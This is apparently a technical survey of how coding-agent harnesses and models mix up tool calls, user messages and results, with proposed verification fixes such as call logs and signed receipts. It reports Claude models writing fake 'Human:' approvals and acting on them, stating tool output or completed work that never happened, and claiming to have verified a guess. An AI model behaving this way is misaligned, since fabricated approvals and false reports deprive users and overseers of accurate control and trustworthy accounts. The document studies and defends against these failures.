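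*Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a thread on LangChain's forum, describes an agent that searched a software manual for changes since version 8.0. It made several normal calls, including searches for the release notes of versions 8.5 and 9.0, but a call for version 10.0 arrived as raw text with all its harmony markers spelled out. The harness found no tool call in the message, so it treated the message as the final answer and ended the run. The text ends with the call token, so the model stopped at the end of its call, unlike when gpt-oss ran on because that token was missing from its settings.

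The developer traced the failure to gpt-oss writing the call on the analysis channel, where only calls to OpenAI's built-in tools belong, instead of the commentary channel. The developer blamed LangChain's code for not handling this case, and another user blamed the model. The two explanations are compatible, since the model departed from the format and the software then passed the misplaced call on as an answer.

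As a workaround, the developer wrote code that finds anything resembling a harmony call in the model's text and turns it into a real one. This makes the search for version 10.0 work, but it also lets ordinary text start a tool. If the manual contained an example of a harmony call and the model quoted it in an answer, the harness would run it. Claude Code is more cautious, according to Ronacher. When it finds the markup of a call in the model's visible text, it asks the model to try again. The retry takes another pass, but it avoids guessing which text was meant as a call.

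## Claude Code sessions with invented user messages and tool results

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, lets a Claude model read and edit files, run shell commands and start other agents in the background. It uses native function calling throughout, but in spring 2026 users reported that Claude had written messages in their name and acted on them. In late May and June, others reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had described tool output that no tool produced.

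### Messages that begin with "Human:"

*Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, a LessWrong post, describes sessions in which Claude Code monitored training runs in a loop without supervision. Between checks, Claude sometimes wrote a message beginning with "Human:" and then acted on it. Some of these messages contained requests to change the monitoring, which Claude carried out. The post has one example from Opus 4.6 and one from Opus 4.7.

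A reply quotes a session with Opus 4.6 from the end of March. Claude had asked whether to commit its work and update CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions. Claude Code then displayed a notice that a background agent had finished an experiment. The next line began "Yes, please commit" and asked for a new default setting in CLAUDE.md. Claude was already reading a file when the user interrupted and wrote, "I didn't type that".

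In this excerpt, a filled circle precedes Claude's text and the harness's notices, and an arrow precedes the user's input. The invented answer has the circle, so Claude Code didn't display it as user input. A harness notice wouldn't contain an answer to Claude's question or a new choice of default, so Claude most likely wrote the line.

Commenters on the post suggested several causes. One suspected that Anthropic had trained the model to predict users' messages. Another replied that any pretrained model can do this, so Claude must have misread or garbled the reserved tokens that normally prevent it. Another comment recalled an attack in which a commercial model repeated the word "poem" several hundred times, then drifted into nonsense and sometimes into passages from its training data. A monitoring loop is also repetitive, but the March session wasn't one. One commenter worried that a model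 that invents a user's permission to skip a test no longer has to choose between obeying and cheating.

### A fault in the harness?

*Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) collects similar cases in which Claude gave itself an instruction and then insisted that the user had given it. In one, Claude decided that Dwyer's typos were intentional and deployed the work. Dwyer at first blamed the harness for labelling Claude's internal messages as the user's, but was less certain in an update to the article because readers had seen the same problem with other interfaces and models, often when a conversation was near the context window limit.

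A bug in Claude Code could have contributed to the March case. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three product changes, but didn't mention invented messages. One change, made on 26 March, was supposed to clear Claude's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn until Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. A model that has lost track of why it is waiting might be more likely to invent an answer. The bug didn't affect Opus 4.7, so it can't explain the reports about that model.

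The same thing happened in a different harness, which a bug in Claude Code also can't explain. *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a thread on the forum for the code editor Cursor, describes a session with Opus 4.7 on 27 May 2026. After the agent offered options A, B and C, a message appeared with the label "Human:", the date and time, and the Chinese for "I choose B" inside a pair of user_query tags. The user hadn't sent it, but the agent acted on it.

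Cursor's staff confirmed two bugs. Cursor itself was prompting the model to continue responses that were already complete, as if they had been interrupted. The model was also repeating labels and tags from its prompt in its output. The staff later posted that the first problem had become much rarer but that they were still tracking the second.

The two bugs suggest how a harness could lead a model to write the user's part. If a harness prompts a model to continue after a finished answer, the most natural continuation is the user's next message. Similarly, in the March session, Claude had asked a question, and the notice about the background agent gave it another turn before the user replied. A monitoring loop also gives Claude repeated turns without a user message. This explanation is a guess, but an experimenter could test it by varying only the text that starts such a turn.

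Anthropic later changed this text. Since July 2026, Claude Code's notifications about background tasks have stated that no human input has occurred, to prevent "fabricated in-transcript approvals from being acted on". The wording implies that Anthropic knew of such approvals. The added sentence may make Claude less likely to trust or write a fabricated approval, but only if Claude takes it into account.

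Other changes to Claude Code don't depend on how the model reads a message. *What Claude Code Has Changed in the Past Two Months* (2026) describes how permission increasingly depends on the path by which a message arrived. According to Anthropic's release notes (2026), messages relayed from other Claude sessions have carried no user authority since 6 June, whatever they contain. But these rules apply to messages that enter a session from outside, and Claude writes the "Human:" line itself. Such a line can't answer a permission prompt, which waits for the user, but it can still lead Claude to do something that needs no further permission.

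### Real markers or ordinary text

The invented messages are presented as a user's words instead of a tool's output, but the same distinction between forging markers and imitating text applies. The tags in the Cursor session come from Cursor's own prompt, so Claude was at least partly imitating ordinary text it had read. In *Claude Code (Opus 4.8) Silently Corrupts All Tool Calls*, edhiblemeer found that a model can also imitate damaged text, in this case corrupted call tags in the history.

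The label "Human:" is harder to classify because Anthropic doesn't publish its chat template or its list of reserved tokens. Many templates put an ordinary role word after a reserved start token, which decoding usually deletes. If Anthropic's template does this, the user would see "Human:" whether or not Claude had generated the reserved token. To forge a complete message boundary, Claude would also have had to generate an end-of-turn token, which should have stopped generation.

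Text imitation is the simpler explanation. Anthropic's first public interface took whole conversations as plain text with the labels "Human:" and "Assistant:", so such transcripts have circulated for years. The answer in the March session has no visible label, so a filter searching for "Human:" would have missed it.

Claude Code saves each session in a file that records every block and its role, so outsiders can tell whether the model or the harness produced a message. A "Human:" line in an assistant block came from the model, while one in a user block that the user didn't type came from the harness. Outsiders can't distinguish a real marker from an imitation, because only Anthropic's servers have the token ids.

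### From an empty result to an invented one

Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, and users opened two issues in Claude Code's public repository within days. Issue 63538 reports that the model makes up tool output, and in one case a user instruction, when some calls in a parallel batch are cancelled or appear empty. Issue 63884 reports that the model states results before parallel tasks have finished.

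*Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) summarizes both issues. Its author sells a handbook on false claims of success by Claude Code and so benefits if the problem seems common. The mechanism it describes is plausible, however, given how the interface works:

1. Claude writes several calls in one message, and generation ends.
2. Claude Code runs them at the same time, and one fails.
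3. The harness cancels the others, whose results come back empty or as a cancellation notice.
4. The next request passes the server's check on ids, because every call has a result, even if some are empty.
5. Claude continues as if the missing output had arrived. It might write that all tests pass, or write out what a command would probably have printed.

The stop worked in this sequence, since Claude wrote nothing between the calls and their results, and the interface worked, since the harness supplied every result. But the results were empty, and Claude then described output they didn't contain. This was text imitation if Claude formatted the invented output like a terminal's, or a bare claim if it only wrote "done". The summary mentions both forms.

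The larger the batch, the more results a single failure could remove. Suppose each command independently fails 5% of the time (a made-up figure). In a batch of eight, the probability of at least one failure is $1-0.95^8$, or about 34%. If one failure can remove all eight results, Claude loses up to 2.7 results per batch on average. If only the failed commands lack normal output, the average is 0.4.

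On 2 June, Anthropic made that change in version 2.1.161 (Ishikawa, 2026, *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.161*). A failed shell command no longer cancels the other calls in its batch, and each call returns its own result. The release note doesn't connect the change with invented output. The change removes one common source of empty results, but a command can still legitimately print nothing.

Issue 63884 needs a different explanation, because the server requires a result for every call before Claude can continue. Claude may write the answer first and make the call later in the same message. Alternatively, the call may start a background task, and the harness can return a notice that the task has started. That notice counts as a valid result even though the data arrives later. The issue's title refers to "parallel tasks", which fits the second possibility slightly better.

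The harness also changed on the day of the model's release, when Anthropic turned on streaming tool execution for all users. This feature had previously depended on a setting, and it presumably starts tool calls while Claude is still writing. Comparing sessions before and after 28 May therefore can't show whether the model or the harness caused the problem. Switching models within the same version of Claude Code would be a better comparison, and some users wrote that the problem disappeared when they went back to Opus 4.7. But people usually switch after a bad session and may start a new conversation at the same time, so the problem might have stopped anyway.

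### Reports without a matching result

*Two unrelated Claude Code Opus 4.8 failures hit the same week* (Yurukusa, 2026) describes further cases from the repository. *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh\*t Up* (therealjhuber) is a first-hand account of one long session, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 includes examples from the company's own use before release. The table lists five cases in which Claude made a bare claim that didn't match the record.

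| Date in 2026 | What Claude stated | What the record showed |
|---|---|---|
| Before 28 May | It was watching code changes for failed tests | No working agent was watching them |
| Late May | A flight cost $891 per person | The search hadn't returned, and later gave about $645 |
| 30 May | A command had returned a long run of consecutive integers | The command had returned an empty list |
| 10 June | A tool had run | The session file contained no such call |
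| 12 June | It had published a release on GitHub and edited files | The logs contained no matching tool runs |

The case from 10 June is the strongest evidence against a display fault, because the user checked the session file instead of relying on the screen. A real call would be missing from that file only if the harness had run it without recording it. Both June cases came after Anthropic stopped cancelling whole batches, and neither description mentions a cancelled call. Cancellation may therefore have made the problem more frequent without being necessary for it.

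The flight price is weaker evidence because Yurukusa is repeating someone else's report. Yurukusa calls $891 roughly twice the real price, but it is 38% more than $645.

Anthropic's example with the code changes fits the explanation about background tasks. A user had asked Claude to watch the changes and fix any failures. Claude started agents that said they were checking in the background but exited after a single exchange. Their statements were genuine tool results, but they were false, and Claude kept repeating them, reporting that it was "babysitting" the tests long after the agents had stopped. It also wrote itself a reminder about the problem and then ignored it.

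### An invented attack

In therealjhuber's session, the invented claims led the user to make a real decision. Claude had merged a code change in the same batch as the command that fetched its review, so the merge ran before Claude could read that the reviewer had blocked the change. A few minutes later, Claude drafted a public note about a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for a model in text it reads. Claude searched for the supposed injected text, found nothing and withdrew the note.

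Twelve minutes later, Claude asked the user what to do about the same attack. The user chose to investigate it, then asked whether it was real. Claude searched the files again and replied that it had hallucinated the attack.

A harness fault may have contributed. In July, Anthropic fixed a bug in which harmless, automatically generated updates to the conversation triggered false warnings about prompt injection. Claude's search of the files found nothing, but such an update wouldn't appear there, so it could still have been the trigger. The details of the attack, including a specific command for skipping checks on new code, still look invented. The account also depends partly on Claude, which narrated some of the events and extracted the quotations from the transcript.

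The session was long, and Claude Code had compacted it several times, replacing older messages with a summary. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents how such summaries can introduce false results. When Claude Code stopped a command at its time limit, the summary sometimes recorded the partial output as a confirmed result, and Claude accepted it in later sessions without checking. Claude would then be repeating a false record from its input, though it would look to the user like a new invention.

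### Anthropic's own tests and later models

Anthropic reports in the system card that Opus 4.8 is markedly more honest in agentic work than earlier models and much less likely to leave flaws in code unreported. This is compatible with the users' complaints, since a model can report the flaws it finds and still invent output it never received. In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude had to find out which model had produced a dataset. A second agent couldn't confirm the answer and guessed Opus 4.7. Claude reported the guess as fact, adding "I verified this myself", but the correct answer was Haiku 4.5.

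The user reports and Anthropic's examples don't establish how often this happens. Anthropic's staff picked the examples by hand from about 5,600 sessions, and the two issues drew only 15 and 11 reactions from other users, according to the summary. If users ran a hypothetical million sessions a day, an error in one of every 100,000 would produce ten cases daily, enough to fill a discussion thread.

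The Claude Code reports cover Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, so they can't show whether later models behave the same way. Anthropic added its warning about fabricated approvals a month after releasing Claude Fable 5, but the release note doesn't identify which model fabricated them.

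## Records of past tool calls kept as plain text

A harness can run every call and put every result in the right field, then later rewrite the calls and results as prose. It usually rewrites them to compact a history that has outgrown the model's context window. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that whatever compaction discards no longer reaches the model.

Harnesses differ in what they drop. According to *Lossless Compaction for AI Agents*, Claude Code first clears the contents of old tool results but keeps the calls, so the model can still see that it ran a command. If that doesn't free enough space, Claude Code asks a model to summarize the history in a separate request. *Tool Memory*, the design notes for a small coding agent, describes dropping all calls and results after each turn and discusses the option of keeping a short text memory in their place. *What the Agent Drops*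 (2026) describes a bug that made one library save only the agent's final answers, so the history showed no sign of any tool.

Switching models is another reason to keep past calls as text. Gemini 3 rejects a past call that lacks a thought signature, which Google's *Thought signatures* describes as an encrypted representation of the model's reasoning. Calls made by Claude have no such signature, so a harness that moves a session from Claude to Gemini has to present them another way. A Gemini plugin for LM Studio, a program for running models, avoids the rejection by writing each past call as "[ToolCall]" with the name and arguments, though it leaves the results in their own field. If a model's chat template has no tool role, the harness can only pass calls and results as text in another role's message.

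The table shows the Tokyo weather query before and after a harness compresses it. The wording of the note in the last row is made up.

| Part | Structured history | Compressed history |
|---|---|---|
| Question | user message about the weather in Tokyo | the same |
| Call | get_current_weather, Tokyo, id "call_1" | missing |
| Result | result for "call_1": temperature 15, sunny | missing |
| Answer | assistant message: "It is 15 degrees and sunny." | assistant message: "It is 15 degrees and sunny. [Tools used: get_current_weather]" |

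The temperature now appears only in an assistant message, without the tool role or an id connecting it to a call. No boundary separates the model's sentence from the harness's note.

### A note that the model began to write itself

In TechNewsWorld's *The Safety Feature That Taught an LLM to Lie*, Avi Cavale, founder of the AI development platform Quarterback, describes a coding agent that summarized its finished turns as plain-text notes to save space. He says these notes led the agent to start reporting work it hadn't done during long sessions. When a user asked it to close an issue, it replied, "Done — issue #377 is now closed." It had called no tool, and the issue was still open. In short or fresh sessions, the same model called the right tools.

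The working hypothesis was that the model had lost track of what it had done and what it had only described, because the summaries mentioned actions but often contained no evidence of the calls. The remedy was a text note after each summarized turn, listing the tools used. It backfired as follows:

1. The model calls a tool, the harness runs it, and the model reports the outcome.
2. The harness compresses the turn to the report and a note naming the tool.
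3. After many turns, the history is mostly requests followed by a report and a note, with no calls in between.
4. The user asks for another action. The model writes a report and a note in ordinary text and calls nothing.
5. The harness compresses this turn too, and it now looks like all the others.

The forged note contains no tool output, so it isn't quite a forged tool result. But it is more convincing than a bare claim because it copies something the harness normally adds.

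Cavale argues that each fabricated turn reinforced the pattern once it entered the history. But if a fabricated turn looks exactly like a real one after compression, the model can't respond to them differently. Write $c(t)$ for the compressed form of a turn $t$, $h$ for the rest of the history and $x$ for the model's next output. Then

$$c(t_{\text{forged}})=c(t_{\text{real}})\;\Rightarrow\;p(x\mid h,c(t_{\text{forged}}))=p(x\mid h,c(t_{\text{real}}))$$

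Compression probably caused most of the problem, because it made every real call look like a report without a call. A hundred real turns would therefore set the same example as ninety real turns and ten forged ones. A forged turn could add to the problem while it was still in the recent, uncompressed part of the history, where real turns still include their calls.

The fix was to keep structural evidence of each tool execution in the compressed history, and to have the system check whether a tool had run regardless of the model's output. In the weather example, a harness could shorten a long result but keep the call and the result as separate entries with matching ids. A model that copies this pattern writes a real call, and the harness runs it.

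This is a company founder's account, with no date, named model or failure rates. The missing rates matter because the agent was already fabricating actions before anyone added the notes, so the notes may have made fabrication more common or only changed its form. Cavale also doesn't discuss an easier repair. Since only the harness should write these notes, it could delete any that appear in the model's output before saving the turn. The model could still copy the genuine notes, but the forged ones wouldn't enter the history.

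### "Do not mimic this format"

Pi is the coding harness whose file-editing tool received invented fields from Claude. When a user moved a session from Claude to Gemini 3, Pi's model library wrote each past call as "[Tool Call: name]" followed by the arguments. On 16 January 2026, a contributor reported that Gemini 3 imitated this text instead of calling tools, and proposed leaving out the unsigned calls and their results. Pi's maintainer tried telling the model not to copy the text.

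The maintainer refused, because Gemini would then have no record of what Claude had done. At the maintainer's suggestion, a coding agent reworded the text for each past call so that it began with "Historical context", attributed the call to a different model, and ended with "Do not mimic this format - use proper function calling." The full working session is on Traces, a site that hosts records of coding-agent sessions.

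There was little evidence that the new wording helped. The agent had written a live test in which Claude made one call and Gemini 3 Pro then had to make another. The first run still used the old wording, yet Gemini made a real call, so the test had failed to reproduce the problem. A second run with the new wording also passed. The maintainer had guessed that the model "eventually" loses track of what the text is. If so, the problem needs a longer history than a single past call.

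OpenClaw, an agent that people talk to through chat apps such as Telegram, uses Pi's library. By March, CoClaw's *Model outputs '[Historical context]' / tool-call JSON instead of a normal reply*, a help page for OpenClaw users, described models that sent the whole bracketed text as their reply, including the instruction not to mimic it. The tools often didn't run. CoClaw blames models and providers that don't reliably support native function calling, and recommends switching to another model. That may well be part of the cause, but a model is unlikely to have produced this exact text unless the library had put it in the history. The library put it in the assistant's own messages, so after fifty unsigned calls the history would contain it fifty times where the model's replies go.

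OpenClaw filters this text out of replies before users see it, but the tool still doesn't run. The library stopped using the text after seven weeks. Since version 0.56.2, released on 5 March, it has sent past calls as structured calls with a placeholder for the missing signature, according to pi-ai's *Changelog* (2026). Pi's release notes explain that the text version had lost structured context. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* describes the placeholder as a last resort that hurts performance.

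### Corrupted calls that came back with the history

The problem edhiblemeer had with Opus 4.8 is better evidence that models copy their own history, because the user could remove the examples and put them back. In long sessions with Japanese text, the opening tags of Claude's calls turned into stray words such as "count" or "court", and the arguments appeared in the chat as raw text. Issue 63875 in Claude Code's repository reports the same symptoms on Windows, also in long sessions with non-English characters in the arguments. After one corrupted call entered the history, Claude kept producing more. It carried on as if the calls had worked, and Claude Code showed the tools as connected, so only a person watching could tell that something was wrong.

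Rewinding the session to before the first corrupted call stopped the problem. Compacting the history also worked, because a summary replaced the corrupted calls. Restarting with the option that restores the raw history made things worse again.

This fits imitation well, but the length of the history could also explain it. Rewinding and compacting both shorten the history, and a long history is one of the conditions in which the problem appears. To separate the two explanations, someone could correct the damaged tags in a saved session without changing its length. Imitation also can't explain the first corrupted tag, because the history had no earlier one to copy.

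Compaction helped here but did harm in Cavale's case because a prose summary removes all examples of calls, good and bad. The model then has to rely on its training and the tool definitions for the correct format.

### Unfinished output recorded as a result

A summary can also misrepresent what a tool returned. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* describes Claude Code summaries that recorded partial outputs as confirmed, although the commands had exited with code 143, which means they were told to terminate before they had finished. The paper attributes the mistake to treating terminal output as if the program had also saved it. For example, a program might print results for 400 files but be stopped before writing any of them to disk. A later session would then start from 400 saved results that don't exist. The errors also persisted across model versions.

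*Slipstream* (2026) gives examples in which the summary changed what the agent had established. In one, the agent had partly verified Tom, the correct answer, but the summary listed only two other candidates as awaiting verification, and the agent never returned to Tom. In another, the summary replaced a confirmed name with an invented one. Such errors trigger no warning, so they become apparent only when the agent fails the task. *Slipstream* therefore proposes checking each summary against the record of what the agent did.

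*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes how an agent has to work out, after compaction, which of its claims it had established. Prose makes this difficult because the same sentence can report a measured temperature or a guessed one.

Losses like these may not matter much for overall performance. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) compared five compaction methods with four frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on three sets of long tasks. No method consistently outperformed letting the model write its own summary, even when the agent could look up its full earlier history in a file. But these scores measure whether the agent completed the task, so an agent could falsely report that its tests had passed, run them properly later and still get full marks.

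### What a model can copy and what it will copy

Cavale draws a general rule from the coding agent. If a model can produce a signal and sees enough examples of it alongside completed tasks, it will reproduce the signal whether or not the task is done. Cavale explicitly counts special tokens among these signals.

It is true that a model can write almost any string, but whether it will depends on the probability. A simple formula shows how examples could matter. Let $p_0$ be the probability that the model writes a false note when its history contains none, and let $b$ be the amount that each example adds to the log-odds. After $n$ examples, the probability $p_n$ satisfies

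$$\ln\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}=\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+bn$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that $p_0$ is 0.01% and $b$ is 0.1. One example raises the probability only to 0.011%, but a hundred raise it to about 69%. Real models won't follow this curve exactly, but a similar one would explain why Pi's test passed with one past call while users had trouble in longer sessions. For a model with enough training in making real calls, $b$ could be close to zero, so even a long history would have little effect. Cavale's rule depends on $b$ being large for every model and every signal, which one anecdote can't establish.

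Models copy structured calls as well. In JetBrains' *When Tool-Calling Becomes an Addiction* (2025), the engineer Denis Domanskii describes an agent that had exchanged about a hundred messages of calls and results while fixing a bug. Asked to summarize its work, the model made another tool call. It did this even after Domanskii removed all the tools from the request, and in one case it tried to write the summary to a file. The harness saved these calls as the summary, so the agent started the task over.

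Domanskii fixed this by turning the whole history into text, the same step that caused Cavale's problem. But Domanskii put the text in a single user message as material to summarize, whereas Cavale's notes were attached to a long series of the agent's own turns. The effects of copying also differ between the two cases. When the model copies a call, the harness can run or reject it, but when the model copies a note, nothing runs and the note leaves a false record. Since some copying seems hard to prevent, it is safer to give the model a history with real calls to copy.

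Reserved tokens are an exception to Cavale's rule only if the serving software stops at them or masks them. The number of examples then makes no difference. The software can't practically stop at or mask a plain-text note, because the note is made of common English words. The protection for reserved tokens fails if the stop token is missing from the settings, as it was for gpt-oss, or if the model spells out a marker that the tokenizer later converts into the real token.

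A harness can also keep a text label for the model and a separate record for itself. OpenClaw's *Transcript hygiene* explains that when an agent sends a message to another session, the harness puts a label before the text to show that it didn't come from the user, and stores the message's origin in a separate field. OpenClaw uses this field to restore missing labels when it rebuilds the history. A model could write the same label in a reply, but that wouldn't fill in the field.

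## Call logs and signed receipts

A harness can also keep a call log, its own list of the tools it has run and what they returned. If a model describes a call that never happened, the log has no entry for it.

### Matching results to calls

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes the records that OpenClaw keeps. For each tool call, the session file has an entry with an id, the tool's name and the arguments. A later entry with the same id contains the output, the time and an error flag. Separate log files record each call's id and when it started and ended. If a call appears in these logs but not in the session file, someone may have tampered with the session.

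Write $L$ for the set of calls the harness has executed, where each entry $(i,f,x,r)$ consists of an id, a tool, its arguments and its result. If the model's text attributes a result $r^*$ to tool $f$ with arguments $x$, the log supports it only if

$$(i,f,x,r^*)\in L\quad\text{for some id } i$$

Suppose the model writes that get_current_weather returned 22 degrees and rain for Tokyo. If the service never ran, $L$ has no entry for the call. If the service returned 15 degrees and sun, the entry has a different result. The condition fails in both cases, whether the model put the false result inside reserved tokens or ordinary text. Marker forgeries and text imitations also have a layout that helps a program find the tool's name and the values, though for text imitations the program has to know which labels to search for.

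*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) avoids this search by having the agent fill in a structured record of each step. A wrapper around each tool server copies every request and response to a log that the agent can read but not change. After the session, a script compares the record with the log. A recorded step with no matching request points to a fabricated action, and any request missing from the record points to an action the agent hid. The script also compares arguments. In the paper's example, an agent reported searching the region Montreal when its request had named Ashburn. Vispute and Kadam are still testing the design.

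### Recognizing a claim in prose

Before a program can check a bare claim against the log, it has to find the claim in the model's prose. Gurram measured how well a fixed set of rules could do this in 734 traces where the agent had executed no call, so the log was enough to show that any tool result it reported was false. Compared with a language model's judgments, the rules were right about 96.4% of the answers they flagged but flagged only 66.3% of those they should have. They missed the rest because they didn't cover their wording.

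Claims about programming work are more varied. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final reports with their call logs, using a collection of 5,851 real sessions. If a claim named a file or command, a rule searched the log for that name. Rules settled 45.2% of the claims, and a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged most of the others. A hand check of 99 of the model's verdicts showed it was far too lenient. The human coder rejected 37 of the 66 claims it had accepted.

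The coder rejected one claim, "All tests pass," because the log showed that the agent had searched test files but never run a test. A program that looked only for log entries mentioning tests would have found several and might have accepted the claim.

### A keyed hash for each result

A log is reliable only as long as only the harness can write to it. A coding agent with shell access might be able to edit the log file. Results can also leave the harness, for example when it passes a conversation to another program. A signed receipt lets the harness recognize its own results afterwards.

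The harness keeps a secret key $K$, which is a long random number. After each call, it computes a keyed hash, or tag, a short string that depends on the key and on every character of the signed data. A common method is HMAC-SHA256, which hashes the data together with the key, then hashes the outcome with the key again. With $i$, $f$, $x$ and $r$ as before and $n$ a number that the harness uses only once, the tag is

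$$t=\mathrm{HMAC}_K(i,f,x,r,n)$$

The values in this example are made up.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Call id | call_1 |
| Tool | get_current_weather |
| Arguments | Tokyo |
| Result | temperature 15, sunny |
| One-time number | 83051 |
| Tag | 9f2c..., 64 characters in all |

To check a result, the harness recomputes the tag from the other fields and compares the two. If someone has changed 15 to 22, the tags differ.

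A model can write 64 characters that look like a tag, but it can't work out the right ones without $K$. A tag has 256 bits, so a guess succeeds with probability $2^{-256}$, or about $10^{-77}$. A model can learn what a tool's output looks like from examples in the history, but they don't help it predict a new tag, which looks random to anyone without $K$.

The agent's tools must also have no access to the key. If an agent can run shell commands and read the key from a settings file, it can compute a valid tag with a few lines of code. *Modelstamp* (2026), a paper on verifying machine-learning files, demonstrates that anyone who holds a shared key can produce valid tags.

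### Old results with valid tags

A model can still copy a tag it has seen. Suppose the weather service returned 15 degrees and sun on Monday, and the result is still in the history with its tag. On Tuesday the user asks again, and the model repeats Monday's result, id and tag instead of waiting for the service. If the tag covers only the id, tool, arguments and result, it is still valid, because the model changed none of them. *Modelstamp* makes the same point about files, since an old file with its old tag still passes the check.

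A one-time number prevents the model from passing off an old signed result as new. For Tuesday's call, the harness draws a new number, say 40718, and accepts only a result whose tag includes it. Monday's result fails because its tag includes 83051. The model could write 40718 next to Monday's result, but the tag would no longer match the data. If the model made no call on Tuesday, the harness has no open number and accepts nothing as new. The harness must therefore record which numbers are open, and it needs an exception for old results that are still in their original place in the history. A unique call id can also work if the harness tracks which ids it has used.

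*TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents genuine, unaltered results from other tasks. In one example, an agent has to cancel order 2941 but receives the status of order 1837, and cancels 1837 instead. Across eight models, three agent frameworks and seven kinds of task, an average of 64.9% of runs ended with such an error. The rate was 96.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 1.9% for Claude Opus 5. The surrounding software delivered the wrong results in these tests, so the models didn't forge anything. But a tag on these results would still have passed verification if it lacked a one-time number or task id. Checking that each result was valid for the current task eliminated the errors in the settings tested.

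### Basu's test of receipts

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system that uses signed receipts to detect false claims. The harness runs each call, stores a signed receipt and gives the model the output with the receipt's id. The model then labels each claim in its answer with a source, such as tool output or its own inference, and cites a receipt. A program looks up the receipt, verifies its tag and compares the claim with the result count and main facts stored in the receipt. The labels replace much of the work of recognizing claims in prose. Between 85% and 92% of responses included labels, depending on the model, and the program treats a response without them as unsupported.

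Basu's formula computes a signed tag from the id, the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. It has no separate one-time number, though the id could serve as one. Basu states that changing the stored result count would invalidate the tag, but the formula doesn't include the count, so someone could change it from 3 to 5 and the tag would still be valid.

The test set has 1,800 scenarios with simulated tool outputs, in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Basu inserted errors into 1,200 of them, 200 of each type, and left 600 clean. The table compares the share of errors that the receipt system detected with the share that a classifier detected using only features of the response.

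| Inserted error | Receipts | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Call that never happened | 94.2% | 65% |
| Wrong number of results | 87.6% | 71% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% | 68% |
| Inference presented as tool output | 82.3% | 72% |
| "Nothing found" despite results | 91.3% | 60% |
| Source the agent never opened | 78.4% | 58% |

Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, with false alarms on 4% of clean responses and 12 milliseconds of added time. But the six types are equally common, so the overall rate should equal their average, which is 87.2%. The 94.2% rate for invented calls is also lower than one might expect, since looking up a nonexistent receipt always fails. The program probably missed the remaining cases earlier, when it had to connect a claim to a receipt.

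A false-alarm rate of 4% can be a nuisance when errors are rare. Two thirds of the test scenarios contain an error. If only 100 of 10,000 real answers contained one, the system would catch about 91 of them but also flag 396 correct answers, so fewer than one alarm in five would be justified.

The test doesn't show that signing helps. Basu inserted references to calls that didn't exist but didn't forge or copy any tags, so an unsigned log with the same contents should have caught the same errors. Signing would matter if someone could alter the stored receipts.

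### Genuine results, misreported

If the weather service returns 15 degrees and the model tells the user it is 22, the log still contains the call and the receipt is still valid. Only comparing the answer with the result reveals the error. Simply searching the result for each number in the answer works poorly, and Gurram's runtime monitor raised false alarms over list numbering and parts of dates.

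In *ToolHACE*, Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) built a dataset for training and testing programs that make this comparison. It has 48,741 examples, each with a user's question, a tool's output and an answer. Some answers are correct, and others contradict the output, add unsupported details, leave out something the user needed or refer to a tool that doesn't exist. Except for omissions, labels mark the exact words at fault. The team made most of the errors by editing correct examples and collected others from small models' answers. Ten people checked 500 examples and agreed with 90% to 97% of the labels, depending on the type.

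The table gives detectors' F1 scores for finding the faulty words. F1 combines the share of marked passages that are faulty with the share of faulty passages that the detector found. A perfect score is 100.

| Detector | Contradiction | Unsupported detail | Nonexistent tool | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on ToolHACE | 71.8 | 83.5 | 81.6 | 79.0 |
| Kimi 2.6, instructions only | 56.1 | 73.8 | 73.6 | 67.8 |
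| GPT-4o, instructions only | 51.0 | 68.9 | 77.5 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on errors in another tool dataset | 57.2 | 30.6 | 53.9 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on answers about documents | 22.1 | 54.8 | 56.0 | 44.3 |

Training on examples from the same process as the test examples made a small model better than much larger ones, but that advantage may shrink on real errors. The scores also include only errors whose type the detector identified correctly, so they overstate how many it would find in practice.

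Contradictions were the hardest type for the best detector, perhaps partly because the faulty passages are so short. A detector gets credit only if the passage it marks overlaps the labelled one by at least 75%, measured as the text they share divided by all the text that either covers. If the labelled passage is "22" and the detector marks "22 degrees", they share two of ten characters, so the detector gets no credit, even though a user would find the warning helpful. When detectors only had to judge whole answers, the model trained on ToolHACE averaged 95.4.

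The examples that Ivanov and colleagues generated for the "nonexistent tool" type are mostly offers, such as offering to book a restaurant without a booking tool, although the definition also includes false claims of having booked something. A high score on these examples doesn't show that a detector would recognize a bare claim such as "I have booked it."

Misreported results seem to be a much bigger problem for coding agents than invented calls. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) classified 339 false or unsupported claims from the collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used. Only 3.8% misstated whether or when an action happened or what it changed, while 69.3% overstated what the work achieved. The sample includes only claims that a user challenged and the agent then retracted, so it may underrepresent errors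 that users rarely notice.

In one case, an agent ran a code checker and kept only one line of the output, which listed 236 files checked and no fixes applied. The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. The call and its output were genuine, but the output didn't show that the code had no errors.

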